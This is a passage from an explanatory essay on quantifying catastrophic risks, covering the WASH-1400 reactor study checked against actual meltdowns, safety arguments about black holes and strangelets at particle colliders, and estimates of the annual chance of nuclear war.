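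The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary that month and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk figures. The industry defended the central estimate. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, had commissioned its own critiques. A comparison that EPRI published after the Lewis review accepted that the error ranges were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and could be too low only by a factor of less than four. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), an article in the journal Nuclear Technology, tested the estimate against operating records, including those of US Navy reactors. It set the same limit on how far the central estimate could be too low, and disputed the word "greatly" in the Lewis group's verdict.

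### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, though little radiation reached the public. Pumps in a secondary cooling loop had stopped, and an unauthorised maintenance procedure kept the backup pumps from delivering water, much as in the example of the mechanic. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck open, while the controls indicated that it had closed. Cooling water drained away, and the operators misread the situation and shut down the main coolant pumps.

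Designers had long concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and Three Mile Island involved both. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history page *The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident rescued the method because the official inquiries called for more of it. Researchers extended the work to earthquakes, fires and operators' mistakes. The 1975 study had also singled out a plant's total loss of electric power as a serious danger, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. A successor study followed in 1990, and the NRC described it as updating, extending and improving the original.

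### Setting the estimate against the record

By 2026 the world's nuclear power plants had run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts is about one. If melts happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly *k* of them when the expected number is λ is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

With λ = 1, this gives 37% for no melts, 37% for one, 18% for two and about 8% for three or more. The chance of five or more is about 0.4%.

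The record contains three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the total is five if reactors are counted instead of accidents. Three is mildly surprising given the study's estimate, while five would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. The table compares both counts with the study's figure and three others. Two of these apply EPRI's factors to the study's figure, and the third is a rate that people often quoted for severe accidents before Fukushima.

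| Assumed rate of melts | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 (four times the study's figure) | 4 | 76% | 37% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the study's figure) | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 (often quoted before 2011) | 0.2 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 240,000 (a twelfth of the study's figure) | 0.08 | 0.01% | under 0.001% |

Neither counting Fukushima as one accident nor counting it as three is quite right. The study's figure is a rate per reactor, so all three reactors belong in the total. But the formula assumes that meltdowns are independent, and a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three, so the 0.4% probability is too low. The observed rate is one in about 6,700 reactor-years if Fukushima counts once and one in 4,000 if it counts three times. Both rates fall within the study's stated uncertainty of a factor of five,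 though the second is at the limit. The record fits badly with EPRI's view that the study's estimate was probably 12 times too high.

The world record is also an imperfect test of a study of American plants. Rasmussen's team examined one pressurised-water and one boiling-water reactor, the two types then in commercial use in the United States, and applied the results to 100 such plants. Chernobyl's reactor was neither type, and Fukushima stood on a coast with unusually severe earthquakes and tsunamis. Reactors also changed after each accident, so a single rate for seven decades is a simplification. American plants have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 22%, so the American record gives little reason to either reject or trust the estimate.

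### Can an accident ever refute the calculation?

Excluding accidents in this way worries John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, argues that nuclear risk calculations have kept their authority through one disaster after another because experts always find a reason why the latest one does not count. He describes four such defences:

- The calculation did not fail, because the accident exceeded the conditions that the plant's designers had to assume.
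- The failure has no bearing on other plants, because the reactor was old, or Soviet, or Japanese.
- The calculation was sound, but people broke the rules.
- The calculation was wrong, but experts have now corrected it.

Downer concedes that each of these arguments contains some truth, and that scientists should not drop a theory at the first contrary result. He objects to the first because choosing which floods and earthquakes to assume is part of assessing the risk. If a tsunami is higher than the designers allowed for, the assessment was wrong. He answers the argument about broken rules by saying that people in institutions have never followed every rule, and that written rules cannot cover every emergency. An assessment that assumes perfect obedience is therefore wrong about human behaviour, just as it might be wrong about earthquakes. Correcting the known errors also does not reveal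 how many unknown ones are left.

The second defence has a poor record. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a meltdown like Three Mile Island's was "practically impossible" in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. After 1986 Western experts treated Chernobyl as a Soviet problem, and after 2011 many treated Fukushima as a Japanese one. Yet Fukushima's reactors used an American design that regulators in several countries had approved and that was still in use at 23 American plants.

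One way to tell whether an exclusion is fair is to check whether anyone stated it beforehand. The Reactor Safety Study stated in 1975, 11 years before Chernobyl, that it covered only American water-cooled reactors, so leaving Chernobyl out of the comparison is fair. Leaving out Fukushima is harder to justify because Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the two plants that Rasmussen's team examined, has General Electric boiling-water reactors with the same type of containment as those that melted down at Fukushima.

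Downer and Ramana (2020) go further in *Empires built on sand*, arguing that experience cannot validate the very low probabilities that experts now claim. The makers of one recent French design estimate one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years, and claims of less than one per million are common. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million would require about three million reactor-years without a meltdown. With about 400 reactors running, that would take about 7,500 years, and the reactors would have to stay alike throughout. A calculation could also be wrong because it left out a route to disaster, and an error range around the known routes would not cover this kind of argument failure.

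They also say that catastrophic accidents have been more frequent than official assessments predicted "by orders-of-magnitude". How far that holds depends on the assessment. Accidents have been three to five times as frequent as the 1975 estimate, but 15 to 25 times as frequent as the one in 100,000 often quoted before Fukushima. The newest designs haven't run long enough for any comparison. Downer accepts that the Fukushima calculations might have been right and Japan merely unlucky, though he finds this very hard to believe. It is therefore easier to show from the record that an estimate is wrong than to confirm that it is right.

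### Looking for weak points

Defenders of the method reply that its main value was always in ranking the routes to a melt, rather than in the total. If an analyst underestimates the probability of every route by a factor of five, the total is wrong but the ranking is unchanged, and engineers can still use it to decide what to repair first. Lewis recommended this use in 1978. Robert Budnitz, a member of his group, said nearly 40 years later that the 1975 study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Three Mile Island supports the claim about ranking, since the study had singled out that kind of accident before it happened.

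The reply does not cover decisions that depend on the total rather than the ranking, such as whether a plant should stand near a city or how large an evacuation zone it needs. Downer and Ramana object that officials have used very low totals to bring back the old division under new names. On their account, the NRC treats an American accident on Fukushima's scale as "hypothetical" rather than "credible", and emergency plans cover small releases but not the largest ones. Analysts can also misjudge a known weak point. After Fukushima, the NRC found that its own assessments had given too little weight to threats to emergency generators, although Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all power as a serious danger 36 years earlier.

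As of 2026, the NRC uses probabilistic risk assessment alongside fixed engineering requirements, such as backup systems and safety margins. When inspectors find a fault at a plant, analysts can estimate how much it raised the annual probability of core damage. An increase below one in a million is rated green, the lowest of four grades, and one above one in 10,000 is rated red, the highest. Operators use similar calculations to support requests to change a plant. The licensing framework that the NRC proposed for advanced reactors in 2024 includes a requirement for a systematic risk assessment as part of the design.

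## Whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth

Rasmussen's team could estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of valves and pumps. Physicists cannot estimate the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth this way, because nobody knows of a component whose failure would do it. They rely instead on theory and on the fact that similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years.

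A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them head-on. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the public alarm to a letter in *Scientific American* that July, in which a reader named Walter Wagner raised the possibility that RHIC would make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that RHIC might make lumps of matter called strangelets, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He thought a strangelet disaster implausible, but the press took up the story. People later had the same fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a much more powerful machine that the European laboratory CERN first switched on in 2008.

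Critics have mainly feared three things:

- Strangelets: ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, and a strangelet would contain a third, the strange quark, as well. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across.
- Stable black holes: if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for a collision to make a microscopic black hole. Theory predicts that it would evaporate almost at once, but one that did not might settle inside the Earth and swallow it.
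- Vacuum decay: empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A collision might then create a bubble of a lower state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### What cosmic rays show

Cosmic rays are particles that cross space at enormous speeds and strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. In CERN's official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated how many collisions comparable to the LHC's these rays have caused. A cosmic ray needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision between two protons. Each square centimetre of the Earth receives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays a second, which amounts to more than 3 × 10²² collisions over the whole surface and 4.5 billion years. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime,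 so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because a cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision makes flies onwards at great speed. In a collider the two beams meet with opposite momenta, and some of the products may be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Speed makes no difference to vacuum decay, since a bubble would grow wherever it formed. But a fast strangelet might break up in the Moon's soil where a slow one would survive, and a fast black hole without electric charge would pass straight through the Earth.

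Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered the black-hole version of this objection. They first argued that microscopic black holes should evaporate, and that any that didn't should keep an electric charge. That charge would have caused black holes made by cosmic rays to stop inside the Earth or the Sun. They then assumed both arguments were wrong and considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral black holes that would fly through the Earth. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is denser still.

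In the theories that allow such black holes, gravity is unusually strong below a certain distance and ordinary above it. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Either-or reasoning is sound here because the two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, much as LA-602 had exaggerated the danger of igniting the air. They concluded that such black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

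### One in two, or zero

In April 2009 the American comedy programme *The Daily Show* sent John Oliver to report on the LHC. He interviewed Wagner, a science teacher who had sued to stop it. According to Schneier on Security's *Mathematical Illiteracy* (2009), Wagner reasoned that the disaster would either happen or not, "and so the best guess is 1 in 2". Oliver replied that he wasn't sure probability worked that way.

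Wagner had only counted the outcomes. John Ellis, the CERN theorist and first author of the safety review, took the opposite extreme in the same programme. ATLAS e-News' *Comedy news show takes on the LHC* quotes him as putting the danger at "zero percent chance", and Physics World reports his remark that nobody with expertise saw the slightest risk. Ellis had far better reasons than Wagner, but "zero" is also stronger than a scientific argument can support, because the argument itself could be mistaken.

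The LHC's years of operation have settled the matter between them less firmly than one might expect. If the chance of disaster had been one in two, survival would have been as likely as not, and nobody would have been left to record the other result. Wagner's number fails because he had no grounds for it.

### Turning a bound into deaths

The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), wrote that a strangelet disaster could happen only if strangelets existed, formed fairly stable lumps and carried a negative charge, and if RHIC could make them. They considered it "exceedingly unlikely" that RHIC could. But as Kent notes, they also wrote that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough to calm fears of total disaster. Physicists therefore looked for a numerical limit based on observation.

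Two groups produced one in 1999. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, at CERN, estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would make in open space. Magnetic fields would slow these strangelets down, newly forming stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. From the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, they calculated that running RHIC for ten years carried at most a one-in-50-million chance of quickly destroying the Earth. Their limit for a slow destruction, taking up to a billion years, was one in 500,000.

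Brookhaven's own panel, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek, used the survival of the Moon. Their limit depended heavily on what they assumed about how collisions make strangelets and how fast the strangelets move. Kent multiplied such limits by the world's population, then about six billion, to get an expected number of deaths:

| Limit for ten years of RHIC | Chance of catastrophe, at most | Expected deaths, at most |
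|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and Kent stresses that all the evidence is consistent with a true risk of zero. He questions whether the limits alone were reassuring, as both groups had at first suggested. He doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. On the usual view that a gamble with lives is at least as bad as its average result, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is no better. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but anyone who rejects the multiplication needs another way to compare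 a small chance of a huge loss with a smaller loss that is certain.

Both groups also misread their own figures. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were at their upper limit of one in 500 million a year, the expected number of disasters in that time would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven panel set a limit of about one in 10,000 on its most cautious assumptions and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed the remark, tightened the calculation tenfold and declined to say what risk was acceptable.

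Kent guesses how the panel went wrong. On those early assumptions, if RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, which would almost certainly not have survived. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if the chance at RHIC were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its existence is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. To exclude a risk with 95% confidence, the expected number of lunar strangelets would have to be three, which makes each of the panel's limits three times weaker.

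### How low would be low enough

Kent took his standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect capped the chance of killing about five people at one in a million a year, or five millionths of an expected death a year. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people, the same standard permits a chance of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If humanity might otherwise last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives lowers the permitted risk to about 10⁻²² a year.

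No observation of the Moon or the stars gives a limit anywhere near that low. Some physicists and officials preferred to compare colliders with asteroids, which might have around a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction each year, and to accept any artificial risk below that. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally.

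Another objection is that his standard counts the danger of an experiment but not its benefits. Kent accepts part of this, but points out that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. The American judge Richard Posner weighed benefits against danger in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to Johnson, he concluded that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.

A cost-benefit analysis of this kind puts a price on everything, including human lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collider's discoveries are worth $500 million more than it costs to build and run, and that each of six billion lives is worth $1 million. Extinction then costs $6,000 trillion, and the project breaks even when the chance of disaster is one in 12 million. At Dar and colleagues' limit, the expected loss is $120 million, so the collider should go ahead. At Jaffe and colleagues'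 most cautious limit, the expected loss is $60 billion, so it should not. The answer depends on which upper limit the analyst treats as the actual probability, and on the price put on discoveries that nobody can predict.

### When the argument itself is wrong

All these calculations take the physicists' reasoning as given. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent had already warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error was "far from negligible" when the purpose was to rule out global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this concern into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that matters is

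P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, disaster is still very unlikely, with a chance of one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the disaster did happen, the report would almost certainly have been wrong, rather than right about a one-in-a-billion risk. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks, because adding one in a million to a 10% chance makes no noticeable difference.

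A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if they all checked as carefully as the leading ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is about 0.3%, far higher than one in 50 million.

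To judge how reliable an argument is, they divide it into three parts. The theory is the general science behind it, the model is the simplified description of the case at hand, and the calculation is the working-out. Each fails in its own way:

- Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity helps to heat it. His theory was inadequate.
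- The designers of Castle Bravo understood nuclear reactions but left out the contribution of lithium-7. Their model was inadequate.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. That was an error of calculation.

An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation all hold. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate given the theory, and the calculation has a 99.5% chance of being correct, the chance that all three hold is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.4%. Even if checking made the calculation certain to be correct, there would still be about a 1.1% chance that the theory or the model was inadequate.

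Wilczek's 1999 reasons for dismissing black holes did not survive later work in string theory. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how physicists replaced one collider safety argument with another as their understanding changed. *Signatures of microscopic black holes and extra dimensions at future neutrino telescopes* (2019) discusses a newer concern. Some theorists have calculated that an evaporating black hole could greatly speed up vacuum decay, so evaporation, which would otherwise make black holes harmless, might set off a disaster. Cosmic rays are reassuring here too, because any that could make such black holes would have done so already.

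A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. As with the reactor's two pumps, the probabilities can't simply be multiplied if the arguments could share a fault. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that both rest on the same false assumption, the total is about one in ten million, some 50 times higher. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for using several lines of argument, so that the evidence from dense stars still applies if the theory of evaporation is wrong.

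### Two objections to the formula

One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the report overstated the danger. That would be a good reply if the estimate were 50%, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. Even if every flaw meant that disaster was impossible, the total in the example would fall only from 1 in a billion to 0.999 in a billion, whereas flaws in the other direction can raise it a thousandfold.

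The other objection is harder to answer. P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is itself a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it. With a reported risk of one in a billion and a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the formula gives:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
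| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how likely an LHC disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, so they work backwards from the risk people would accept. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, the chance of catastrophe must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as CERN's has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They consider it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, and say that the 2008 review should not be the last word.

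However, a flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and the known flaws in this debate have turned out to be harmless. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the cosmic-ray argument did not account for the fact that only survivors can look back. They corrected it with a model of when planets form, and their new limit was below one in a trillion a year, stricter than Dar and colleagues' limit. But a few harmless errors cannot establish the figure that Ord and colleagues ask for. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of flawed safety arguments end in disaster would take about 2,000 flawed arguments and no disasters.

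The formula is therefore much more useful for casting doubt on a reported probability of one in a billion than for producing a better one. It also points to work that would help, such as the independent recalculation that Ord and colleagues recommend. They also recommend having a "red team" try to show that the experiment is dangerous while a "blue team" assesses it objectively.

### The lawsuits

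Opponents of the LHC asked judges to act as that second team. Wagner hoped to stop the machine with *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, but a federal court in Hawaii dismissed the suit in 2008 because it lacked jurisdiction. CERN, an intergovernmental organisation, has legal immunity in its host countries, Switzerland and France. When Johnson wrote in 2009, no court had given an opinion on whether the LHC was dangerous. Someone who expects a court to answer "safe" or "unsafe" could easily mistake the Hawaii dismissal for a finding of safety.

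Johnson thinks a judge who did reach that question would struggle. The plaintiffs wanted an injunction, an order to halt the work, and courts normally decide whether to grant one by weighing the harm to each side. That method starts to fail when the alleged harm is the end of the world. The judge also could not find a neutral expert, because physicists have an interest in protecting their careers and everyone has an interest in the Earth's survival.

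He proposes that judges examine the reliability of the reasoning instead of trying to settle the physics. They would ask whether the theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, and whether the scientists might have been credulous or biased. This is close to Ord and colleagues' approach but adds human motives, which there was some reason to consider. The physicist Francesco Calogero wrote in 2000 that many colleagues seemed to care more about public relations than about complete objectivity. Ellis told Physics World in 2010 that the LHC safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". He may only have meant that the physics was already clear, but a judge would have wanted to know how hard the reviewers had looked for errors.

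### Larger colliders

Experiments at the LHC have found no microscopic black holes. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (Gamsızkan, 2024) examines what two proposed successors might detect. They would collide protons at 27 and 100 TeV (trillion electronvolts), compared with the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV. On safety, the paper refers to *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016).

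Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis of dense stars for the larger machine, again assuming that black holes do not evaporate. They also corrected a simplification in Giddings and Mangano's work that, in the case they checked, left out between 30% and 50% of the black holes the Earth would trap. The error didn't affect the earlier conclusion, which didn't depend on that number.

The new analysis ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge. With seven or more dimensions, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter before the Solar System ended. With six dimensions, they could consume the Earth in roughly 100,000 to a million years or more. The evidence from white dwarfs excludes these only if gravity becomes strong at an energy below 7.3 TeV. If it becomes strong at a higher energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov concede "some loophole", because cosmic rays would make too few black holes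 that a white dwarf could stop. Gamsızkan repeats their result for more than six dimensions but does not mention the loophole.

The gap matters only if black holes fail to evaporate, which Sokolov and Pshirkov regard as contrary to quantum theory. Still, it means that an argument from white dwarfs that holds for one collider may not hold for the next. Sokolov and Pshirkov suggest that the gap could be closed by better measurements of cosmic rays, or by finding old neutron stars in the dense gas clouds near the centre of the Galaxy, where cosmic rays would have had plenty of matter to hit.

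## The chance of nuclear war, year by year

Everyone accepts that a nuclear war is possible, but people disagree about how likely one is. No nuclear war has followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and a common either-or reassurance is that deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate) therefore works. In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer known for his work in cryptography, summed up this attitude as "let's not mess with success". He had looked for studies of how often deterrence could be expected to fail and found none.

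Two former American defence secretaries disagreed about nuclear deterrence: James Schlesinger expected the country to rely on it "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara said that doing so "will destroy nations". Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* treats this as a disagreement about how likely deterrence is to fail in a given year. If the chance is one in 100 million, Schlesinger is right for all practical purposes. If it is 1%, a child born today will more likely than not live to see a nuclear war.

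### What 81 years of peace can support

A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a simple estimate from a record without failures. After *n* years with *k* events, the chance of an event in the next year is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of nuclear war at 1/83, or 1.2%, per year, given that there has been none in the 81 years since 1945. Counting from 1955, when Hellman thinks the United States and the Soviet Union both had enough warheads for mutual deterrence, raises the estimate to 1.4%.

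The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. With no years of experience it gives one half, the same "50-50" that people use when they have no idea. The starting assumption matters less after 81 years, but replacing it with another standard one, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, still cuts the estimate to 0.6%.

Another approach is to test possible rates against the record. If the annual probability of nuclear war is *p*, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%, so the record counts strongly against any higher rate. It does little to distinguish between lower rates, since the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is 92% at a rate of 0.1% a year and 99% at 0.01%.

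The supersonic airliner Concorde shows that a perfect safety record can be misleading. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Because Concordes had made so few flights, that one crash took the plane from the best fatality record in the world to the worst. Before the crash, its tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Hellman argues that near misses can warn of nuclear war in the same way.

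Near misses are ambiguous evidence of the risk of nuclear war, because in each one something also stopped the disaster. The public list of them is also incomplete, since governments keep many incidents secret. Andrew Bennett thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk, though case studies cannot give precise estimates.

### Only survivors can count the years

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be counting the years without one. Anyone able to inspect the record might therefore find no such war in it, however high the risk had been.

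A record of years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of a low risk if few such wars would leave anyone to study it. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 92%. If it is 3% a year, the chance is 8%, so the record favours the lower rate by about 11 to 1. But if only one war in ten would leave anyone to study the record, then among the histories that still contain such people, 99% are free of nuclear war at the lower rate and 48% at the higher. The record then favours the lower rate by only about 2 to 1. If no war left anyone, it would favour neither rate.

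Some philosophers reject this correction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He could not have observed any other result, but he can still reasonably conclude that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, peace would be evidence of a low rate even if war meant extinction.

The disagreement matters less for smaller wars. A single bomb on a city would leave almost everyone else alive to record it, so the absence of such attacks since 1945 is good evidence that they are not frequent. That absence is much weaker evidence about wars that would kill everybody.

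### How small chances accumulate

If the chance of war is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over an 85-year life | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 9.5% |
| 0.33% | 3% | 25% | 28% |
| 1% | 10% | 57% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 92% | 95% |

Laplace's rule gives a chance of 100/182, or 55%, of nuclear war in the next hundred years. Compounding its annual figure of 1.2% over the century would give 70%. That is too high because the 1.2% is an average over rates that might be much higher or lower, and each further year without nuclear war would be a reason to lower it.

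The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is plainly false. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years. He uses a constant rate anyway because nobody knows when the next crisis will come.

Assuming a steady annual risk can be harmless when estimating a long-run total. A century with 99 years at 0.5% and one crisis year at 40% has a 63% chance of war, the same as a century at a steady 1%. But the steady figure would be twice the true risk in an ordinary year and a fortieth of it in the crisis year. It also doesn't show that preventing one crisis could remove much of the danger.

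Estimates made during a crisis vary widely. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compared the danger to playing Russian roulette once a year, up from once every 15 years. With one bullet in six chambers, that is a rise from about 1% a year to 17%. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting report on nuclear risk in 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%.

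### From a crisis to a war

Hellman's first analysis, in 2008, followed a single route. As *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports, he estimated a 6% annual chance of an event that could start a major crisis, based on three such events in 50 years. He gave each a one-in-three chance of becoming a crisis as serious as the Cuban one, and each such crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. His total implies another 10% to 50% for escalation from there to full-scale war:

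- Low: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% a year
- High: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year

He regarded this as a lower bound because it left out every other route.

Since then he has used a simpler argument. A rate of 10% a year is too high, because the chance of surviving 66 years of it is only about one in 1,000. He considers 0.1% too low because it would mean deterrence could last about 1,000 years, through some 15 major crises at the past rate of one in 66 years. He therefore estimates the rate at about 1%, meaning anything from a third of 1% to 3%.

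His upper limit is much better supported than his lower one, which depends on how dangerous a major crisis is. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With one crisis in 66 years, the yearly risk from such crises is about 0.5% to 0.8% at Kennedy's odds and 0.015% at Bundy's. At Bundy's odds, 15 crises would have an 86% chance of passing without nuclear war.

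Hellman has good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic. American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges on Soviet submarines without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. A Soviet submariner later said that one captain had ordered his nuclear torpedo armed before another officer persuaded him to stop. American leaders who favoured invading Cuba did not know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons. These facts justify raising Bundy's estimate of the risk, but they don't show by how much.

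### A false alarm

A war could also start because one side mistakenly believes it is under attack. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled how this could happen between the United States and Russia with a fault tree, the kind of diagram Rasmussen's team had used for reactors.

American operators respond to warnings in stages. A signal from one type of sensor, such as a satellite that detects hot exhaust, prompts a first conference. If another type of sensor, usually ground radar, confirms the signal, they hold a second conference to assess the threat. If they still think an attack may be under way, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

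From 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year. Three of those years had two second-stage alarms each, and the other four had none. No American alarm is known to have reached the president as a possible attack in progress. The closest Russian equivalent came in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine and Russia's leaders decided not to respond.

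A simplified calculation with the model's average inputs shows how the risk arises in calm periods:

1. The American record averages about 0.86 second-stage alarms a year. If Russia has as many, the two countries have 1.7 a year between them, or about 63 over the 37 years that the model covers.
2. If none of the 63 reached a national leader, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1/65.
3. A leader has faced such a decision once, in 1995, and did not launch. The same rule gives the next leader a chance of launching of 1/3.

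The annual chance of war by this route is therefore

1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.9%

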